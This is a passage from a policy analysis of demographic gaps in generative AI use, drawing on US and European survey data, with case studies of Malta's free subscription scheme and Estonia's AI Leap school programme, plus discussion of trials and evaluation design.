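| Teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024 | Household income above $75,000 and under $30,000 | About 74% and 41%, then 84% and 67% | 33 → 17 | 1.8 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 0.9 |

The ChatGPT questions had the same wording in both years. The figures on doing some work with AI come from Lin, and the dates of those surveys come from The Spokesman-Review (2025). The figures for teenagers come from Neowin's *US teens from richer families are more likely to have heard of*. The 74% is approximate because Neowin gives only an average increase of about 10 points for the higher-income groups.

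The clearest widening is between people with a bachelor's degree and people who stopped at high school. It appears on all three measures, so it is not just an effect of ChatGPT becoming more popular. To check whether chance could explain it, we need the margin of error for a change in the log-odds gap, which combines the uncertainty of all four rates:

1.96 × √(sum of 1/(n × p(1 − p)))

With an effective sample of 1,000 in each group and year, the margin of error is about 0.3. The gap between the bachelor's and high-school groups grew by almost 0.5, which is probably a real increase, while the gap between the postgraduate and high-school groups grew by only 0.1, which could be chance. Much of the change therefore came from people with bachelor's degrees catching up with postgraduates.

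For use of ChatGPT for work, by contrast, the ratio and log-odds gap both fell, as use among workers with a high-school education or less rose from 8% to 17%. But with 500 workers per group, the margin of error would be almost 0.5, which is more than the fall in either comparison. The rise of 0.2 in the log-odds gap for doing some work with AI is also about the size that chance could produce, even with 2,000 workers per group.

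The two questions about work also measure different things. A warehouse worker who once asked ChatGPT to explain a new safety rule has used it for work, but would probably not say that AI does some of his work. If both trends are real, more workers without degrees are trying AI while graduates are using it for more of their work.

The figures for teenagers measure awareness, and a narrowing gap is easiest to explain there. Most of the richer group had already heard of ChatGPT, so awareness had more room to rise in the poorer group. But the log-odds gap also fell, which would not have happened if the poorer group had simply followed the same logistic curve as the richer group after a fixed delay.

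None of these series extends to the present. Pew's 2026 report changed the question and gives chatbot use by income but not by education. The series can't start earlier either, because Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) reports use only among people who had heard of ChatGPT (32% of graduates in that group had used it as of July 2023). For American adults, then, the trend by education stops in early 2025, and the only reading by income is from 2026. The most recent evidence by income is the widening that RAND reports among parents and teenagers.

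### From any use to frequent use

Park (2026) reports in *The Gender Gap in AI* that American men and women are now equally likely to use chatbots, but that men use them more often. In August 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used one. By February 2026, the rates were 50% for men and 47% for women, a difference small enough to be chance. Daily use was 27% among men and 20% among women.

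Dividing daily use by any use gives the share of users who are daily users:

Men: 27/50 = 54%

Women: 20/47 = 43%

If 50% of women used chatbots, the same share as men, and 43% of those women still used them daily, about 21% of all women would be daily users. That would remove only about 1 point of the 7-point gap in daily use between men and women. The rest is because male users are more likely than female users to use chatbots daily.

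Men in the survey were also more likely than women to use Copilot (22% vs. 13%) and to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% vs. 25%). The benefits people perceive can therefore differ between groups even when equal numbers use the tools.

Pew did not publish daily chatbot use by gender in 2024, so the gap in daily use may have been larger then and may also be closing, but later than the gap in any use. The new question wording may have helped close the gap in any use if more men than women had tried a chatbot once and stopped.

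A similar shift could happen between income and education groups, because people who start later seem to use AI less often. In the RPS, 24.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in a given week in August 2024, and 10.6% used it every workday. In November 2025 the figures were 35% and 12%. The share of weekly users who used it every workday therefore fell from 44% to about 34%. The newcomers either were lighter users than the first group or had not yet found many uses for it.

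The second possibility would make the gap temporary. Bick and colleagues propose that workers make a one-off effort to learn to use AI for something with an obvious benefit, then apply it to other tasks with little extra effort. They expect workers to use AI more deeply as they gain experience. If they are right, a group that starts two years late will be about two years behind in depth of use, but will catch up once the first group runs out of new uses, which may take a long time if AI keeps improving.

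In the third quarter of 2025, NORC found that daily use of AI for personal activities was similar across education levels. Graduates were the most likely to use AI occasionally and the least likely to avoid it. The education gap outside work was therefore mainly in whether people used AI at all, while the gender gap was mainly in how often they used it. This suggests that inequality does not always shift to frequency of use. At work, graduates were the most likely to use AI weekly.

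Benefits differ by income even among people who already use AI. Bailey reports Census Bureau figures in which 53% of users with incomes above $150,000 said AI makes them more productive, compared with 30% of users with incomes under $25,000. Very roughly, combining these with the shares of households that use AI gives:

$150,000 or more: 76.7% × 53% = 41%

Under $25,000: 40.2% × 30% = 12%

The richer group is 1.9 times as likely as the poorer group to use AI, but 3.4 times as likely to both use it and feel more productive. The second figure combines household use with individual opinion, and people without a job have less reason to think about productivity, so the true difference in benefit could be smaller.

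### Normalization or stratification

Normalization, the view that gaps close as use spreads, has more support when the measure is any use of AI. In 2025, Europe's education gap in AI use was smaller than its gap in internet use had been at a similar level of use. The American gender gap in any use has almost disappeared, and the awareness gap between richer and poorer teenagers halved in a year. But the narrowing of gender or age gaps does not show that income gaps will close, since women and older people do not lack money or schooling in the same way. The best American evidence on the trend by education, from 2024 to 2025, goes against normalization.

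Stratification, the view that advantaged groups keep finding ways to stay ahead, fits the evidence on frequency, benefits and payment better. Part of that evidence could still reflect an early stage of adoption, when ratios between groups are always high. But on the S-curve, a log-odds gap of 1.03 means the ratio can never exceed e^1.03, or 2.8, even at the start. Upper-income households are about five times as likely as lower-income ones to pay for AI, and in Epoch AI's figures people in the higher-income group are six times as likely to use Claude. The income groups are not identical to Pew's, but ratios this high suggest that use of paid and specialised tools is more unequal than use of chatbots in general, and not only because the tools are newer.

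These gaps could still narrow if prices fall or if free versions gain the features that people now pay for. But a new and more expensive tool would open another gap, and a survey that asks only about "AI chatbots" would miss it.

The next few years should help show whether lower-income adults are only adopting chatbots later than upper-income adults or will level off at a lower rate. At recent speeds, 80% of upper-income adults would use chatbots by around late 2027. If lower-income adults follow with a constant delay, 59% of them would use chatbots at that point. If their use will eventually level off at 62%, only 50% would. A survey the size of Pew's could distinguish these outcomes if it kept the 2026 wording. It would also have to publish daily use by income. Otherwise, it could record the income gap in overall use closing, as the gender gap has, without showing who uses AI every day.

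## Policies to narrow the gaps, and the evidence for them

A policy can narrow a gap only if it removes a barrier for the group with the lower rate of access, awareness or use. In May 2026 Malta began offering residents a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft Copilot if they finish a two-hour online course. The offer removes the price of a paid chatbot and teaches people to use one, but it can't help anyone who is offline or whose employer blocks AI.

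| What holds people back | Policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The price of paid versions | Free or subsidised subscriptions | Malta's free year of ChatGPT Plus or Copilot |
| No connection or computer | Subsidised broadband and devices | Estonia's Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access in every school in the 1990s |
| Not knowing what AI can do | Public information | Estimates of time savings that researchers gave to Danish workers |
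| Not knowing how to use it | Courses for adults | Estonia's planned training platform for 100,000 people |
| An employer that doesn't support it | Duties on employers, or agreements with unions | The literacy provision in the EU's AI Act |
| No guidance at school | School programmes | Estonia's AI Leap |

Getting every American online would remove at most about 3 points of the 25-point income gap in chatbot use. The better argument for subsidising broadband and computers is that people who have only a phone benefit less from AI.

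### Malta's free subscriptions

The Government of Malta (2026) announced a scheme with OpenAI and Microsoft in which people get the subscription only after they complete the course. According to the official service page, *AI for All* (2026), the scheme is open to citizens and residents with an active eID, the state's online identity account, and they have to finish three modules.

More than 29,000 people started the course in its first seven weeks and 15,839 finished it, according to Business Now. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reported that about 32,000 had finished by November. That is a high share for a voluntary course, about 6% of Malta's population, which heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free* puts at about 520,000.

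Ministers refuse to publish the agreement with OpenAI, calling it commercially sensitive, so the cost is not public. At ChatGPT Plus's list price of $240 a year, 32,000 subscriptions would cost $7.7 million, but a government buying in bulk probably pays less.

Malta's education gap in generative AI use was 57 percentage points in 2025, which is a good reason to try to narrow it. In OpenAI's announcement, the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, promised to reach every citizen "regardless of their background". The totals don't show whether the scheme is doing that. An online course that requires an electronic login will be easiest for people who already do most things online, and many of them probably used a free chatbot before they enrolled.

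### How a universal offer can widen a gap

Suppose that a government offers the same free course to everyone, and that everyone who takes it becomes an AI user. Three in ten non-users accept in the higher-income group, but only one in ten in the lower-income group:

| | Use before | Non-users who accept | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 60% | 30% | 72% |
| Lower income | 40% | 10% | 46% |
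| Gap | 20 points | | 26 points |

Both groups gain, but the gap grows by 6 points. This doesn't have to happen, because the lower-income group contains more non-users who could benefit. If 15% of non-users in each group accepted, use would rise to 66% and 49%, and the gap would shrink to 17 points. With t for the share of non-users who accept and p for the share already using AI, the gap widens when:

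t(lower) × (1 − p(lower)) < t(higher) × (1 − p(higher))

Here 60% of the lower-income group and 40% of the higher-income group do not use AI, so the gap widens if lower-income non-users accept at less than two-thirds the rate of higher-income non-users.

The offer in the table creates 18 new users in total for every 100 people in each group. If all 18 came from the lower-income group, its rate would reach 58% and the gap would almost close. But 30% of lower-income non-users would have to accept, three times the share of them that accepted the universal offer. Restricting eligibility won't achieve that without better ways of reaching people.

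Free subscriptions can also go to people who already use AI. If 10% of the higher-income group and 4% of the lower-income group claimed one, and all of them already used a free chatbot, the gap in use would stay the same and the gap in access to paid versions would grow by 6 percentage points.

### Estonia's AI Leap

AI Leap, Estonia's national programme for upper secondary schools, promises students access to AI tools whatever their economic background. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, the pilot year covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers. It had a budget of €4 million, or about €160 for each eligible student and teacher. Half came from the education ministry and half from private partners.

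Teachers got free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and training, in August 2025. Students got their own application in late January 2026. It runs on ChatGPT, but a student who asks for an essay on Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for. The designers wanted students to work out answers themselves. They also worried that students with strong study skills would use ordinary chatbots to get further ahead, while others used them in place of their own thinking.

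Take-up looks very different depending on what one counts:

| Measure | Students | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the app | About 20,000 | 100% |
| Had activated an account by March 2026 | 7,700 | 39% |
| Used it each week | Just under 3,850 | 19% |

OpenAI says the programme reaches over 20,000 students, which is roughly the number who could use it. Fintech Baltic reported that the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said in May that about half of them used it.

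Students who tried the app were lukewarm about it, with an average satisfaction of 3.07 out of 5 among 182 students, according to the Korean article *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), which compares OpenAI's report *Responsible AI in Education* with its sources. The app asks questions before it answers, and it competes with free apps that answer directly. If teenagers with the least help at home are the most likely to go back to ordinary ChatGPT, the programme could miss the students it was meant to protect.

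The national programme's first year also left out a large group, vocational students. Their schools joined only in autumn 2026, a year after the academic schools, according to the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). That year's expansion was to add 38,000 students, including new tenth-graders, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. If vocational students in Estonia more often have less-educated parents, as they do in many countries, the first year favoured the better-off.

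Schools within the programme also differed. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in its student scheme describes interviewing 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. The biggest surprise was the size of the gap between schools. At some, people did not even know how to create an account. Five schools can't represent all 154, but the finding shows that access can still be unequal when entitlement is equal.

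The University of Tartu, with Stanford University and OpenAI, is running a large randomised trial of the app's effect on learning, and expected results by the end of 2026. The trial could also show whether AI Leap narrows any gap, if the researchers report results separately by parents' education or by school.

Guidance from teachers may matter more than the AI app itself. A 2026 survey by the think tank ThinkYoung of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries found that 79% had used AI for homework, but only 47% had received guidance on how to use it. Among students without guidance from a teacher, 36% had AI do assignments for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Teachers who give guidance may also set different homework, so the guidance may not explain all of the difference.

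### Training for adults and support at work

Estonia is also planning an AI training platform for adults, minu.eesti.ai. The state is offering a partner €10 million to build it, run workshops and produce 1,000 short lessons (Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026)). The target is at least 100,000 participants, so meeting it would cost at most €100 per participant. A week later, the education ministry asked why the state could not expand its existing training sites instead (Daily Baltic's *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal* (2026)).

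The partner will promote the workshops through social media, direct mail and professional networks. Professional networks reach accountants more easily than cleaners. A target of 100,000 people also gives the partner a reason to recruit whoever is easiest to recruit. A separate target for people without higher education would give it a reason to recruit them too.

People with less education seem to want AI training. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked American workers about such training in November 2025 for Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026). About 38% thought it was important, but only 16% said their employer offered any, according to the news story *Workers who want AI training the most are using it the least*. Workers without a degree were among those who valued training most, and among the least likely to get it or to use AI.

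In its original form, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which applied from February 2025, required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a weaker version, under which it and national governments would only encourage such measures. Either version mainly helps people whose employers already use AI, and does little for workers in firms without AI and nothing for retired people.

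Training also takes time, and people with insecure jobs have the least to spare. *(404) Job Not Found* (Oduro and Akanegbu, 2026) describes disadvantaged American workers who struggle to fit courses around their other responsibilities and often find that the courses lead to short-term, badly paid work. A union could bargain for training during paid hours, which would deal with the lack of time but not the poor jobs that follow. It is uncertain whether this would raise AI use, because in the seven-country surveys employers' encouragement predicted use but training by itself did not.

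### What the trials found

None of the experiments below shows whether a policy narrows the income gap in use, but each covers part of the question.

The best evidence that a first experience of AI changes later behaviour comes from an experiment run soon after ChatGPT's release. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave writing tasks to 453 graduates in professional jobs and let a random group use ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Two weeks later, those who had used it in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to use it in their jobs. After two months they were 1.6 times as likely, perhaps because the others were discovering it for themselves. All the participants had degrees, so the trial can't show whether people without them would respond as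 strongly. Most adults have also heard of chatbots by now, so they would learn less from a first session.

*Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that compared education groups directly. Some of the 1,174 adults were randomly given an AI assistant, which removed about three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education. The gap was still there in a later exercise without AI, so the assistant had made up for a difference in skill without removing it. About two-thirds of the less-educated participants had used AI before, which suggests that they were keener on it than most people with little education. The trial also did not measure whether participants went on using AI.

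That distinction matters, because AI can help less-educated people more and still increase inequality. Suppose that graduates score 60 on a task and other people score 50. With AI the scores are 70 and 67.5, so the gap shrinks by three-quarters, from 10 points to 2.5. Now suppose that people use AI at the EU's rates for high and low education, 49.0% and 22.3%:

Graduates: 60 + 0.490 × 10 = 64.9

Others: 50 + 0.223 × 17.5 = 53.9

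The average gap is now 11 points, slightly wider than it was without AI. If 49% of both groups used AI, the gap would be about 6 points. This may be why, as Imas argues in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, AI appears to narrow gaps in controlled studies, while outside them people who already have advantages tend to adopt it more.

Skill with AI also seems to matter among people with similar schooling. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, randomly gave AI access to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. On tasks beyond what the apprentices had learned, AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points without reducing their immediate understanding of the tasks. The gains were generally larger for apprentices with above-median AI literacy. This supports combining access with training, as Anand and Idan also recommend, but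 the study did not randomly assign AI literacy, and the more AI-literate apprentices may have been better at IT.

Information and encouragement have weaker effects. The Danish workers who received estimates of time savings hardly changed their use of ChatGPT. In *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), a researcher built an AI study assistant for econometrics students at a selective Chilean university and encouraged a random group to use it before an exam. The encouraged students were more likely than the others to know about the assistant and to say they used it, but they did not consider it more valuable.

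In a study listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, American adults choose between AI services with randomly varied monthly fees and access conditions. Participants must have used an AI assistant or be interested in one. The study can show how much price matters to them, but it may show little about non-users with no interest, whom policymakers find hardest to reach.

### Whether lower use is a harm

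Most Americans who don't use AI give lack of interest as a major reason, and its lasting benefits for ordinary people are uncertain. One objection, then, is that a government that tries to get them to use AI is promoting a product they have declined. The Chilean experiment gives this objection some support, since encouragement got students to use the assistant but didn't make them value it more.

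But not all non-users have chosen to avoid AI, since some have never heard of chatbots. The trials also show that AI helps people without degrees with particular tasks. A programme can respect people's choices by aiming to inform them. A government with this aim would count a retired bus driver as a success even if he spent an hour with a chatbot, asked it about his pension and decided not to use it again. It would not expect every group to use AI at the same rate, and would worry more about gaps in awareness, skill and access.

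### Whether subsidies mainly serve the companies

A free year is also a well-known way to win customers. Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus* explains that when the year ends, Maltese users can pay or go back to the free version. If one in ten of 32,000 people went on to pay $20 a month, the companies would take in about $770,000 a year. A school system faces a bigger risk, because it can't easily change supplier after it has trained its teachers. In a risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned and summarises, ethicists at the University of Tartu warn that a supplier's price rise could strain the state budget, and that an Estonian-built alternative might be worse and less secure.

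A company can profit from a programme that also helps poor families, as publishers do from school textbooks, so what matters is the terms. Malta lets people choose between two suppliers, and Estonia does not allow students' conversations to be used to train the underlying model. OpenAI's own education report recommends independent evaluations that suppliers can't veto. Malta keeps the price secret, which makes it impossible to judge whether the money would have done more good in a library with staff who can help.

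### Acting now or waiting

Technology companies regularly move paid features into cheaper versions, so a government that buys AI subscriptions today may be paying for something that will soon be free. If lower-income adults are only two or three years behind higher-income adults, they may catch up without help.

Waiting for the gaps to close on their own will do harm if they don't. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tracked the browsing of American households and found that the income gap in ChatGPT adoption was, if anything, growing up to 2024, though poorer households may still catch up. However, cheaper subscriptions will not help people who don't know how to use AI, or whose employers discourage it. Governments therefore have good reason to wait before funding subscriptions, but little reason to delay basic training, which people can also use with later free versions. Governments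 can also limit the risk of acting early by starting with small trials and short contracts.

### People, jobs or schools

Programmes for people on low incomes direct money to those who use AI least, but in the United States a low income cutoff would exclude many households that use AI almost as little. Some people also avoid programmes that mark them as poor.

Much of the gap among workers seems to come from differences in their jobs, and people who use AI at work are more likely to use it at home. Helping employers of clerical and care staff adopt AI could therefore increase those workers' use in both places, whereas general support for workplace AI would go mostly to firms and occupations that already use it. Neither approach would reach people without jobs.

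Schools reach almost every teenager, including those whose parents can't help, and they are the right place to deal with teenagers' heavy reliance on chatbots. But they change the adult population slowly. If adults between 18 and 80 were spread evenly across ages, each year's school-leavers would make up about 1.6% of them. Ten years after a school programme began, 84% of adults would have left school before it started. To help adults without degrees sooner, a government would do better to start with workplaces, and with libraries and job centres for people who don't work.

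### How to tell whether a programme worked

To find out whether a policy has narrowed a gap, a government needs more than the number of people who signed up. It has to decide in advance which gap it wants to change, such as the gap in weekly AI use between adults with and without higher education. It then has to ask both groups the same questions before and after the policy, and compare them with similar people who were not offered the programme.

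Suppose that a random half of each income group receives an invitation to a free course. At the start, 66% of the higher-income group and 41% of the lower-income group use AI. A year later the rates are:

| | Invited | Not invited | Effect of the invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
| Lower income | 51% | 46% | 5 points |
| Gap | 21 points | 24 points | Narrows by 3 points |

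The gap fell by 4 points, from 25 to 21, among the people the government invited, and by 1 point among everyone else, so the government should credit the course with only 3 of those 4 points. The rates for the invited group have to include everyone who received an invitation, whether or not they took the course.

Detecting a small effect on a gap requires a large survey. With 1,000 people in each of the four cells, the margin of error for the 3-point narrowing is about 6 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 3,900 people per cell, or more than 15,000 in all. The course's effect on use within the lower-income group is easier to detect, because the effect is 5 points and the margin is about 4.

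The evaluation should also record whether people can catch a chatbot's mistakes and whether it helped them get something they needed, such as a benefit they were entitled to, because having opened an account doesn't show either.

Malta offered its course to everyone, so it has no comparison group. It could still create one by sending reminder letters, with an offer of help in person, to a random half of the people who have not enrolled. Eurostat's 2025 figures show the national education gap before the launch, although limiting the comparison to people aged 25 to 54 would keep students from distorting it. The first free subscriptions run out in spring 2027. A survey that summer could show, by education and income, who paid to continue, who went back to a free version and who stopped using AI.
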